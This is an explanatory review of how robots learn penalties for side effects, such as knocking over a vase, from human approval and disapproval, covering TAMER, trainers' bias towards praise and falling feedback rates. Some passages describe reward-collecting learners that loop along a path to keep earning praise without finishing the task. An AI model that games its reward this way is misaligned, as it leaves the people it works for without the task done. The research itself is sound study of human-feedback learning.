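# Positivity Bias and Trainer Fatigue in Human Feedback to Robots

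## How a trainer's approval and disapproval become a penalty for side effects

A person, called the trainer, can teach a robot without programming it or demonstrating the job. The trainer watches the robot work and signals, action by action, how good or bad its behaviour was. This signal is called evaluative feedback, and it may be a key press, a score or a spoken "no". It suits jobs that people can judge better than they can perform. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete but whose comments still help. Most work on evaluative feedback has been about teaching tasks, but the same signal can also teach a robot what damage to avoid while it does a task. In that use, two habits of trainers become a worry. Many people praise more than they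 punish, and many give less feedback as a session goes on.

In this example, a household robot carries a cup from the kitchen to a table in the living room while a trainer sits nearby with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. The shortest route takes six moves, but on the third the robot would knock over a vase on the bare floor. A second route goes round an armchair, takes ten moves and touches nothing. The robot takes the shorter route and breaks the vase.

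The route lengths are only illustrative, but the vase example appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The paper predicts that a robot rewarded only for moving the box "will probably knock over the vase". *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) simulates a version in which a robot heads for a goal across a floor with vases, some on carpet and some on a hard surface.

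### Why the robot breaks the vase

To choose a move, the robot needs a description of its situation, called the state. In Anand and Saisubramanian's simulation, the state holds the robot's two coordinates, whether there is a vase, and whether the floor has carpet. An action is something the robot can do in a state, here a step in one of four directions, and the policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Each action has a number called a reward, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest total reward. If every move has a reward of −1, the shortest route has the highest total.

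The total usually includes a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come, so the robot adds up r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 1, the six-move route totals −6 and the ten-move route −10. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses a γ of 0.95, which would make the totals about −5.3 and −8.0. The short route has the higher total either way, so the calculations from here on leave out discounting.

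The vase is part of the robot's state but not its reward, so breaking it is a negative side effect, meaning an undesired effect of the robot's actions that its task reward does not account for. The robot's sensors may well detect the broken pieces. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) separates observing an effect from recognising it as undesirable. For example, a robot may detect the scratch it made on a wall but have no information that scratches are bad. The paper also describes real cases that no designer had planned for. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess round the house, and one in South Korea locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor.

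An engineer who anticipates the broken vase can give the robot a negative reward for breaking it. Nobody can anticipate everything in every home, though, and people differ in what they will tolerate. Another approach penalizes the robot for any change it makes to its surroundings, but Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that this can penalize welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. Feedback from the person who lives with the robot avoids both problems, provided the person gives it.

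Anand and Saisubramanian use a narrower definition, "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects". The word "immediate" matters when a trainer has only an approval key and a disapproval key. The trainer can object to the move that breaks a vase, but no single move is to blame for a carpet that wears thin after a hundred crossings. The formal definition in Saisubramanian and colleagues includes both cases. It uses a function N(ζ, E) that gives the probability that a sequence of states and actions, ζ, causes a side effect in an environment E. However, their method for learning from feedback handles only the case where ζ is one action in one state.

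### The TAMER loop

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method in which an agent learns from a trainer's presses of two keys. The agent builds a model of the trainer, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. It then repeats the same loop at every time step.

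At the start of each loop, the program takes any signal that has come in since the last step and works out which action it was about. This is easy with a household robot that takes several seconds over each move, because the trainer is judging the move they have just seen. But one of Knox and Stone's test tasks used a simulated car that acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react, so they split each signal among the recent actions, giving each a share equal to the probability that the trainer meant it. They assumed that a press comes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action it judges, with every delay in that range equally likely. For a press at the end of a step, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three eighths each.

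Next the program corrects its model. In the simplest version the prediction is a weighted sum w·f, where f is a list of numbers that describe the state and action and w is a list of weights. If the trainer's signal is h, the error is h − w·f, and the update is

w ← w + α(h − w·f)f

where α is a small step size. Where several actions share the credit, f is the credit-weighted sum of their descriptions. Suppose that the robot's model predicts 0 for stepping into the vase, that a single feature with the value 1 describes that step, that the disapproval key sends −1 and that α is 0.2. One press brings the prediction down to −0.2 and a second brings it to −0.36. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it was. Knox and Stone chose this because a silent trainer "may not be paying attention" or may have stopped altogether.

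The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up predicted feedback over future steps, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does with reward, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it. The values in Ĥ need not match the trainer's actual signals, as long as they rank the actions in the same order.

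Knox and Stone found that an agent always taking its top-rated action usually did not get stuck, which they attribute to the trainer's disapproval. A good trainer keeps punishing an unwanted action until its predicted feedback drops below that of some other action, and then the agent tries the other one. Without that disapproval, such an agent tends to repeat what it already does.

Agents learn quickly in this loop. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The other learning programs in the comparison had cleared few or no lines by then, though some later cleared hundreds of thousands after playing thousands of games.

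TAMER is still a poor fit for the vase problem because it discards the task reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, classes it as reward replacement. Knox and Stone left the reward out on purpose, to give the trainer full control of what the agent learns. The trainer must therefore use the same two keys to teach both the way to the table and the danger of the vase. An approval after the third move could mean "you are getting closer" or "you did not break anything". A robot with a reliable task reward needs only the second message, so it makes sense to keep that reward and use the trainer's signals to teach what the reward leaves out.

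### From key presses to a penalty function

The robot instead learns a penalty function, which estimates how bad the side effects of each action are in each state. In Anand and Saisubramanian's method, the robot picks a state and an action and asks the trainer to approve or disapprove. Approved actions are labeled "acceptable" and disapproved ones "unacceptable". In the household case, the trainer presses a key unprompted, so the robot first uses the first step of the TAMER loop to work out which action the press was about. This combination is an inference from the two methods. Anand and Saisubramanian tested the version in which the robot asks, as part of a larger scheme in which it also chooses the form of the question.

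The labels distinguish between no side effect, a mild one, such as breaking a vase on carpet, and a severe one, such as breaking it on a hard floor. A disapproval key doesn't indicate severity, so every disapproved action is labeled severe unless the trainer can add a note. Trainers may also disapprove of different side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues model a strict trainer, who disapproves of every action with a side effect, and a lenient one, who disapproves only of those with severe side effects. The robot learns from the strict trainer that breaking a vase on carpet is as bad as breaking one on a hard floor, and from the lenient trainer that breaking one on carpet carries no penalty.

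No trainer can judge every action in every state, so a classifier has to predict the missing judgments. Anand and Saisubramanian use a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on a label. Its only inputs are whether there is a vase and whether there is carpet, not the robot's location, so one disapproved collision in the hall can raise the penalty for every vase on a bare floor in the house. A mistaken approval can affect predictions just as widely.

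The last step replaces each label with a penalty of 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a similar method, giving an approved action a penalty of 0 and a disapproved action a fixed penalty k, the largest side-effect penalty in the problem.

Anand and Saisubramanian's robot initially assumes that none of its actions has a side effect, so every penalty starts at zero. Only disapproval can raise a penalty above zero. Approval confirms the zero, but it also helps the classifier identify the cause of a side effect, since approved moves across empty floor help it attribute the side effect to the vase rather than to moving.

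### Adding the penalty to the task reward

With a penalty function in hand, the robot plans its route again using

R(s, a) = θ₁·R_T(s, a) + θ₂·R_N(s, a)

R_T is the task reward, R_N is the learned penalty, and the fixed weights θ₁ and θ₂ set how much each counts. Anand and Saisubramanian set both weights to 1.

The paper's penalties are positive numbers (0, +5 and +10), and each move in the vase simulation has a cost of +1. Both are costs, meaning rewards with the sign reversed, and the robot looks for the route with the lowest total. To use the formula as a reward that the robot maximises, both signs have to be reversed, so that each move has a reward of −1 and R_N is 0, −5 or −10. If the penalties stay positive, a robot that maximises reward will gain +10 for breaking the vase.

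| Route | Total cost before any disapproval | Total cost with a penalty of 10 | The same total as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six moves, through the vase | 6 | 16 | −16 |
| Ten moves, round the armchair | 10 | 10 | −10 |

The detour adds four moves, so the robot takes it only when θ₂ times the penalty exceeds θ₁ times 4. With both weights at 1, a penalty of either 5 or 10 is enough. If θ₂ is 0.3, even the severe penalty of 10 counts for only 3, so the robot goes back to the path through the vase. Avoiding side effects also raised the average cost of reaching the goal in another of Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations, where a robot crosses a city and damages grass on the way. That cost was about 36 for a robot with no knowledge of side effects and about 51 for a robot with full knowledge of them.

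Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer not to use weights, because minutes spent on a detour and the price of a vase are in different units and somebody has to tune the exchange rate between them. Their robot puts the task first, but its total may fall short of the best possible one by a set amount, called slack. Within that limit, it reduces side effects as far as it can. They calculate the smallest sufficient slack by solving the task twice, once with all actions and once without the harmful ones, and taking the difference, which for the cup and the vase is 10 − 6 = 4. Given that slack, any penalty above zero should send the robot round the armchair, whereas with a weighted sum a small penalty might not be enough. Neither method works if the penalty is still zero because nobody pressed the key.

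Anand and Saisubramanian explicitly assume that feedback is immediate and accurate whenever it comes, and that the probability of getting it does not change with time or with the state. They simulated the trainer in the vase experiments and left studies with real users for later. In the 2022 experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, approval from a strict trainer, designed never to miss a side effect, cut the damage substantially with 500 judgments, but that is a lot to ask of a person. Their earlier paper, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), reported that different kinds of feedback introduce different biases into what the robot identifies as a side effect.

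Real trainers are unlikely to meet either assumption in full. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) note in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* that earlier research found people give robots more positive than negative feedback. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped giving any feedback by the end of the fifth game. Anyone who wants to learn a penalty from two keys therefore needs to find out how often trainers signal disapproval when they should, and whether that changes over a session.

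## Measuring how much trainers favour praise

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, made an early count of trainers' praise and punishment using a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. They asked 18 people to teach the game's simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie stood between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could turn left or right, pick things up, put them down, or use one object on another. She had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had roughly 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each.

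The trainers dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, and the length of the drag set the message's value between −1 and 1. They could not tell the robot what to do. They trained for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could then bake alone. Seventeen of the 18 trainers succeeded.

Thomaz and her colleagues found that, on average, 69.8% of their 18 trainers' messages were positive. They first attributed this to learning, since a robot that improves earns more praise. But they then found that most trainers were already sending more praise than punishment in the first quarter of their sessions, well before the robot behaved correctly. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that 16 of the 18 did so.

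This is good evidence of a skew towards praise, but it doesn't measure how much of the praise was undeserved. Nobody recorded how many of the first-quarter actions were good. The robot was acting more or less at random, so many of its actions must have been useless, but some random moves, such as picking up the flour, can be right. The game also penalised the worst mistakes automatically. Putting the eggs in the oven, for example, gave the robot a reward of −1 and restarted the attempt, so the trainers may have had less to punish.

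Thomaz and colleagues interpreted some of the positive messages as guidance rather than judgment. Trainers could attach a message to an object by clicking on it, and 15 of the 18 sent messages about the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Praise for an empty bowl probably meant something like "use this next", because no correct step produces an empty bowl worth praising. The learning program could not distinguish guidance from approval and treated both as reward for what had just happened. With the household robot, a trainer who presses the approval key to encourage it to continue towards the table may end up rewarding the move that has just broken the vase.

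### Forty-six trainers counted again

Knox and Stone reanalysed the logs of two earlier studies in which people had trained TAMER agents with two keys worth +1 and −1. In one study, 27 people taught an agent to play Tetris. In the other, 19 people taught a simulated car to get up a hill by rocking back and forth between two slopes. Knox and Stone totalled each trainer's positive and negative reward over the session. Forty-five of the 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward, and the other, who taught the car, had given equal amounts.

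The strongest evidence of a bias toward praise comes from eight Tetris trainers whose agents cleared fewer than 10 lines a game, with many averaging less than one. All eight trainers still gave more praise than punishment. It is hard to believe that most of those agents' moves deserved praise, though even a poor player sometimes makes a sensible move, and a trainer may praise a move for being less bad than the last. Generous praise may also have contributed to the agents' poor play, because an agent praised for nearly everything has little to learn from.

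The skew also depends on how much weight the robot gives to future reward. In a later experiment, Knox and Stone had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk teach a simulated robot to find its way through a small grid. All the trainers whose robot considered only immediate reward gave more praise than punishment, but most trainers whose robot gave the greatest weight to future reward punished more than they praised.

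The people in all these studies were teaching figures on a screen. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), also involved a physical robot, Leonardo, but its finding that people use positive and negative feedback asymmetrically came from the kitchen game. A trainer whose own vase has been knocked to the floor may object much more quickly than someone watching a cartoon cook. Having a physical robot in the room may also make people more reluctant to scold. The kitchen, Tetris and driving data can't show whether either effect occurs, so anyone collecting feedback for a penalty function should measure the skew in their own trainers.

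### How to measure it

The measurement needs a log with one entry per action, showing what the robot did and every signal the program credited to that action. The simplest figure is the share of praise, P/(P + N), where P is the number of positive signals and N the number of negative ones.

When signals vary in strength, their sums matter as well as their counts. Suppose a trainer sends seven positive messages of 0.3 and three negative messages of −1. Praise makes up 70% of the messages, but the positive messages add up to 2.1 and the negative ones to −3, so by strength the trainer favours punishment. Of the two published figures, the 69.8% from the kitchen is based on message counts, while the 45 out of 46 comes from comparing sums.

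Two plain keys don't remove the problem, because people can press a key several times for emphasis. Knox and Stone told their grid trainers that the rate of feedback determined its strength. A tally of key presses would count five quick presses for one good move as five pieces of praise. It is safer to count how many actions drew approval and how many drew disapproval, and to record the number of presses separately as a measure of strength.

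The next step is to split each person's session into quarters, as in the kitchen study, and recalculate the figures for each quarter. Using each person's own session allows for people training for different lengths of time. The early quarters are the most useful because the robot makes most of its mistakes then. The share of praise should normally rise as the robot improves. If it stays at 70% while the robot goes from mostly wrong to mostly right, the trainer was probably too generous at the start and too harsh at the end.

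None of this proves a bias without an independent judgment of each action. In the table below, three imaginary trainers each watch 100 moves, and all three have a 70% share of praise.

| Trainer | Good moves | Bad moves | Praise | Disapproval | No signal | Share of praise | Bad moves that drew disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 30 of 30 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 30 of 60 |
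| C | 40 | 60 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 70% | 15 of 60 |

Trainer A has no bias, since 70 moves were good and 70 drew praise. Trainer B praised all 40 good moves and 30 of the bad ones. Trainer C never praised a bad move but let 45 of them pass without a signal. Subtracting the percentage of good moves from the share of praise gives 0 points for A and 30 points for both B and C. That difference is a fair first estimate of the skew, but it doesn't show that B gives the robot false information while C gives it too little. The last column separates B from C and matters most for a penalty function, which only disapproval can raise.

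The share of praise is nearly useless on its own for judging how trainers respond to side effects, because it depends on the robot's route. A perfect trainer who judged every move would give 83% praise on the short route to the living room, where five of the six moves are harmless and one breaks the vase, and 100% on the route round the armchair. A better measure is the fraction of harmful moves that drew disapproval, but estimating it precisely takes many harmful moves. If a robot hits 20 objects and the trainer objects to 12 of the collisions, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 81%. Halving the interval's width would take about 80 collisions. Few people would let a robot break that many objects, so the measurement probably has to use staged collisions with cheap or unbreakable objects, or a simulation.

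Measuring this bias also requires independent judgments of whether each move was good. In a simulated task, a program can often work out whether a move was on a best route. In a home, the judgment depends on whether the particular person minds the move's effects. One option is to show the trainer a recording afterwards, one move at a time, and require a judgment of each, though a trainer who was biased during the session might be just as biased in the review.

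### When every move gets a verdict

An experiment by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, gives some reason to trust judgments made one at a time. They asked 40 people on Mechanical Turk to help train a school of virtual dogs and analysed the answers of 39. Each dog started at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles. It was supposed to follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, keeping off the four garden tiles at the bottom right.

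The grid allows 24 moves from one tile to the next. Each person saw every move once, in random order and with a different dog each time, and responded to each move using a slider. The slider ran from "a mild but uncomfortable shock" (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to "a few delicious treats" (+1). They had to answer before going on to the next dog.

The average answer was −0.03, which is not reliably different from zero (p = 0.21). On this layout, 12 of the 24 moves end on a garden tile and 12 end on the path or at the house, so accurate feedback would average about zero. A strict judge might have gone lower, because four of the moves that end on the path lead away from the house.

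So the skew towards praise doesn't appear in every judgment people make. The experiment differed from the kitchen in several ways, and its results don't show which difference removed the skew. The sample of moves was fixed in advance, each dog was new to the trainer and would not return, and trainers had to respond to every move. In the kitchen and in Tetris, trainers chose when to respond and built up a history with a single learner.

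The answers also show that people meant different things by approval. Ho and colleagues found two large groups among the 39 trainers. Fifteen rewarded moves in the right direction and punished the others. Sixteen judged by the type of tile, so they rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. Someone teaching the task may see this second pattern as undeserved praise, but a penalty function needs something close to it, because a harmless detour should carry no penalty. Before calling a trainer too generous, the person measuring has to decide whether "good" means useful or merely harmless, and tell the trainer which to judge.

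Ho and colleagues also found a problem with adding up strengths. After telling people to treat the slider as balanced, with praise and scolding equally far from nothing, they asked whether a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by two praises, or nothing at all. Twenty-five people thought the dog would prefer the first, seven thought it would prefer nothing and seven saw no difference. For a shock followed by a biscuit, people split evenly, 16 to 16. At moderate strengths, many people seem to think that praise outweighs a scolding of the same nominal size, so feedback that adds up to zero on the slider may not feel neutral to the person who gave it.

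### Why praise outnumbers punishment

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that trainers treat the robot as a social being that needs encouragement, and may feel bad about punishing it. This fits the early praise in the kitchen and the praise for the failing Tetris agents. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), a theoretical paper, describes a toddler struggling to open a box while her mother smiles and encourages her. The child hasn't opened the box, but she can take the praise to mean that she is going about it the right way. Someone who praises a Tetris agent that never clears a line may mean the same.

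The evidence for this explanation is thin, though, because it consists mostly of the skew it is meant to explain. Thomaz and colleagues planned a better test, a new version of the game with a separate way to send general encouragement. If the ordinary messages then became less positive, encouragement would have been part of the cause. That would be a problem for a side-effect learner, because the robot attaches encouragement to particular moves, some of which may be harmful.

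Trainers may also favour praise because they believe it teaches better, as a number of the kitchen trainers said in interviews. However, few people training virtual dogs seem to favour praise as a deliberate policy. Ho (2015), in *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, a master's thesis on early versions of the dog experiments, reports how 39 trainers described their methods after judging the 24 moves. Of these, 87% said they had used a mixture of rewards and punishments, 10% mainly rewards, and one person mainly punishments. Those who reported a mixture may still have used more of one than the other.

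Ho also looked for types of people who are more generous. In an experiment where people trained one dog over several days, dog owners gave more net reward than others on a test sequence (1.16 against 0.44), and political liberals gave more than conservatives (1.20 against 0.01). In a longer repeat with 41 people, neither difference was statistically significant. The samples are small, but these results would not let a researcher predict a trainer's skew from a questionnaire.

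Trainers may also punish at first and then stop because nothing seems to happen. A reinforcement learner like Sophie does not react visibly to a negative message. It changes a stored number, and the effect may not show until the robot is next in the same situation. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that trainers may take this as the robot ignoring them, and they proposed a robot that undoes an action after punishment. Their data support this explanation indirectly. Many trainers tried the messages attached to objects early on, then gave them up because they "did not seem to be working". The program did in fact treat those messages like any others. One of Knox and Stone's grid trainers had the reverse experience, reporting that the robot hardly responded to reward and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Both cases suggest that people shift to whichever signal appears to have an effect.

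A session log can help explain why a trainer rarely objects to bad moves. If the trainer objects to eight of the robot's first ten bad moves but only two of the next ten, the trainer may have given up, although tiredness would produce the same pattern. If the trainer objects to only two of the first ten, the reluctance was there from the start, and a wish to encourage the robot or a belief in praise is a more likely reason.

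### Praise as a message

The explanation with the most experiments behind it is that trainers use praise to tell the learner that an action was right. Ho and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement, where the teacher gives rewards for the learner to collect, like food in a maze. The two look the same when a pigeon has one lever to press, but they differ when a task has several steps, because a learner that collects rewards may find a way to keep collecting them without finishing the task.

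Suppose a trainer rewards the dog for each step along the path and for leaving the garden, and punishes it for stepping into the garden. The dog could walk up twice and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and left back to the start. If the rewards on this loop outweigh the punishment, the loop is a positive circuit, meaning that each lap earns net positive reward, and a dog that only wants rewards may never go into the house. A trainer who thought of praise as an incentive would notice this and reward the intermediate steps less, but one who thought of it as information would have no reason to, since each of those steps was correct.

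In the 24-move experiment, the answers for the six-step loop added up to +1.20 on average. By their own account of what a dog would prefer, 36 of the 39 trainers had created at least one positive circuit. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half used a scale of physical consequences (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and half used a scale of words, from a harsh scold to strong praise. A positive circuit was created by 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one, so people used physical rewards in much the same way as praise.

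Ho and colleagues also tested whether people stop praising a learner once it knows the task. In one experiment, 37 people trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over several days whatever the trainer did. After two perfect days, people still gave the correct intermediate steps a reward of about 0.65 out of a possible 1. In a longer version, 41 people watched seven perfect days in a row. Their rewards for those steps had fallen to about 0.43, and the total reward for the six-step loop was no longer reliably above zero.

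Three larger experiments, with 180 people each, used learners that actually responded to feedback. Some learners tried to collect as much reward as possible, and others treated each signal as a clue to what the trainer wanted. People usually managed to teach the whole task to the second kind. They often failed with the first kind, because the learner went back along the path to earn more praise. Even then, the trainers did not cut their praise for intermediate steps, which counts against the idea that people quickly drop a signal that isn't working.

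These experiments explain why trainers keep praising a robot after it has learned, and so why feedback to a competent robot can be overwhelmingly positive without any bias. They explain the skew toward praise early in training much less well. A trainer who uses praise only to mark correct actions should have punished most of what a Tetris agent did while it was playing badly, and in the 24-move experiment people did use punishment as freely as reward. The results are still encouraging for a robot that interprets approval as "acceptable" and disapproval as "unacceptable", because most people seem to mean roughly that.

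The last of the larger experiments tested something close to a side effect, dirtying a carpet. Instead of a dog, people taught a virtual four-year-old called Alex, who liked playing in mud and tracked dirt into the house. Alex had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet, and the trainers could scold him, praise him or do nothing. People managed to teach him to keep to the wood with every type of learner, including the reward collectors, which often failed to reach the bathroom. Praise for staying on the wood and scolding for stepping on the carpet both helped. Only scolding could raise a penalty on the carpet, so Alex's success doesn't show that scolding alone would have been enough.

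## Measuring the fall in feedback and finding its cause

Disapproval can raise a penalty only while the trainer keeps giving it. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, report that trainers in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little afterwards, and suggest that people may get tired of pressing buttons. Trainers may also go quiet because they are bored, or because the robot now does the job well. These causes call for different remedies, and some kinds of silence do not harm a penalty function. If a trainer stops praising good moves but still objects whenever the robot breaks a vase, the robot still gets the feedback it needs.

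### Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen

Cobot was a chat program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people typed to each other in virtual rooms. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) gave the program nine options to choose from every few minutes, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or starting a "roll call", a local word game in which people chime in to agree with a statement. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish its latest choice, and the program counted everyday gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker rewards or punishments. Between May and October 2000, Cobot made 63,123 choices and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, or about one event for every twenty choices. Of those users, 218 gave 20 events or fewer, while one, called User M in the paper, gave 594.

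People gave Cobot less feedback overall as the five months went on. The average reward per choice fell, but that alone could also have meant that Cobot was annoying people more, because punishments subtract from rewards. Isbell and colleagues therefore also added up the feedback while ignoring its sign, and this total fell too. The longer journal account, *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), reports the same decline for all users together and separately for two of the most enthusiastic trainers, User M and User S.

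Their graph shows a running average (total feedback divided by the number of choices so far), which is slow to reveal a change. If people give 0.10 units of feedback per choice for the first 30,000 choices and 0.02 for the next 30,000, the running average at the end is 0.06, three times the current rate. Subtraction recovers the current rate: (60,000 × 0.06 − 30,000 × 0.10) / 30,000 = 0.02. When logging a robot's training, it is better to plot the rate in separate blocks from the start.

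Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. First, LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so a feature that amused them at first could irritate them within a few months. Second, once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding correct choices or to punish occasional mistakes. Their main evidence for the second reason is User M. Cobot learned a policy for M that chose roll calls 99% of the time, and its behaviour shifted strongly towards them whenever M was in the room, but M's feedback still dwindled.

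That is consistent with M being satisfied, but after months of roll calls M might equally have been bored with them. M may also have visited less often. The averages apparently include choices Cobot made when M wasn't there, so they don't distinguish M being absent from M being present but giving no feedback.

Thomaz and colleagues expected a similar decline in Sophie's Kitchen because they thought people would get used to the job, but the ratio of messages to robot actions rose over the first three quarters of the session. Trainers averaged 0.77 messages per action over the whole session (standard deviation 0.18), and by the third quarter many were sending about one message per action or more. In interviews, trainers said they sent more messages once they realised that these were helping, even when the robot showed no immediate response. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, because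 the robot's gains only showed when it restarted after a failure.

Some actions may have received no judgment even when the ratio was above one. Sophie kept moving while the trainers worked the mouse, and if two messages arrived during one action, the program used only the later one. The published graphs also stop at the third quarter. Most importantly, trainers decided when to finish, so anyone who got tired could end the session, and a long decline in feedback was unlikely to appear.

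The two settings differ in nearly every way that might affect the feedback rate. Sophie's trainers had one robot, one task with a clear end and a payment that rose with the robot's skill, and they could see progress within a single sitting. Cobot's users were unpaid and had come to chat. Their training had no end point, and Cobot blended the preferences of everyone in the room, which made it hard for any one person to see their own influence. A household robot probably starts out like Sophie, when its owner spends an evening teaching it the way to the living room, and becomes more like Cobot after a month in the house. The rise in feedback in Sophie's Kitchen is therefore weak evidence that people will keep giving feedback to a robot they live with.

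### Getting the rate right

The feedback rate is the number of signals per robot action. As with the share of praise, a single figure for the whole session can mislead. Suppose a trainer responds to 90% of bad moves and 30% of good ones throughout the session. Early on, 60% of the robot's moves are bad, so the trainer responds to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of all moves. Later, only 10% are bad, so the trainer responds to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%. The rate has almost halved, although the trainer is as attentive as before.

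The log should therefore record separate rates for harmful and harmless moves in each block of the session, using the same independent judgments needed to measure praise. For a penalty function, the 90% is the figure to watch. As with praise, it should count moves, not key presses. The log should also record whether the trainer was in the room, because a robot that works all day will make many moves that nobody sees.

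Measurements of how much feedback people give should include those who give none. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) excluded four of the 48 participants in its virtual-reality experiment for giving no feedback. This is reasonable when the aim is to analyse the feedback, but it makes trainers seem to give more feedback than they do, and it leaves out the trainers who are the worst case for a penalty function.

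### Five causes and a staged collision

Any of five causes could produce a genuine fall in feedback. Trainers may become tired or less attentive, which is trainer fatigue. They may get bored with behaviour they have seen too often, or be satisfied that the robot is good enough to need no more comment. They may give policy-dependent feedback, judging each action against how the robot has been behaving, so that an action that has become routine gets little feedback. They may also stop because they believe their feedback has no effect.

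The most informative single test is to insert a clear error early in the session for some trainers and late for others. The researcher could program the robot to knock over a light plastic vase while carrying its cup, at move 20 for a randomly chosen half of the trainers and at move 200 for the rest. Each trainer should see only one collision, because the first would make them more alert to a second. Afterwards, the researcher asks whether they noticed it, to distinguish trainers who saw the vase fall but pressed nothing from those who missed it because they were looking at a phone.

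| Cause | Praise for routine good moves | Response to a late staged collision | What should bring feedback back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Falls with time spent, whatever the robot does | Slow, or missing because the trainer did not notice | A rest |
| Boredom | Falls with repetition | Missing if attention has wandered, though the surprise may revive it | A new task, even without a rest |
| Satisfaction | Falls once the robot does well | One slip may pass, but repeated slips draw disapproval | A lasting drop in the robot's performance |
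| Policy-dependent feedback | Falls as the good move becomes usual | Stronger than the response to an early collision | A change in the robot's habits |
| Belief that feedback has no effect | Falls after signals that the robot seemed to ignore | Noticed, but no key press | A visible response to a press |

These predictions are inferences from the definitions and from the studies below, and a real trainer is unlikely to show just one of the patterns. The test needs a fair number of people because each contributes a single yes or no. If 16 of 20 trainers object to the early collision and 10 of 20 object to the late one, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 58. With 80 trainers in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 16 to 44.

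A trainer's response to a single collision doesn't always show whether they are satisfied or tired. By Isbell and colleagues' account, a satisfied user may ignore an occasional mistake, as a tired one would. Repeating the collision two or three times should separate the two, because a satisfied trainer who sees the robot getting worse has a reason to resume giving feedback. In a home, though, the first collision may already have caused damage.

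### Teaching or only critiquing

Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, tested whether the role of teacher makes people give less feedback. Their main hypothesis was that teachers would give far less once the agent seemed "good enough". If so, people who did not think they were teaching might train better agents. A competing hypothesis was that teachers would give more feedback because they were more engaged.

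Undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and used two keys to judge where it placed each piece. The researchers told one group of 27 that the agent was learning from them. They told another group of 30 to critique a recording of an agent learning, although the agent was learning from this group too. They compared how often the two groups gave feedback over nine blocks of 80 placements, and tested how well the agents played after each block.

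The groups did not differ reliably in feedback frequency or in their agents' final skill. Because the sample may have been too small to show a difference, Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factors were 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for final skill, so the data were over four times as probable if the role made no difference as under the range of differences the researchers took as the alternative. By convention, a factor above 3 counts as substantial evidence.

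This result does not rule out satisfaction as the cause, since a critic can also tire of praising an agent that plays well. It is stronger evidence against the idea that people stop when they think their feedback is useless. The critics pressed keys as often as the teachers did, even though they believed they were watching a recording that no key press could change.

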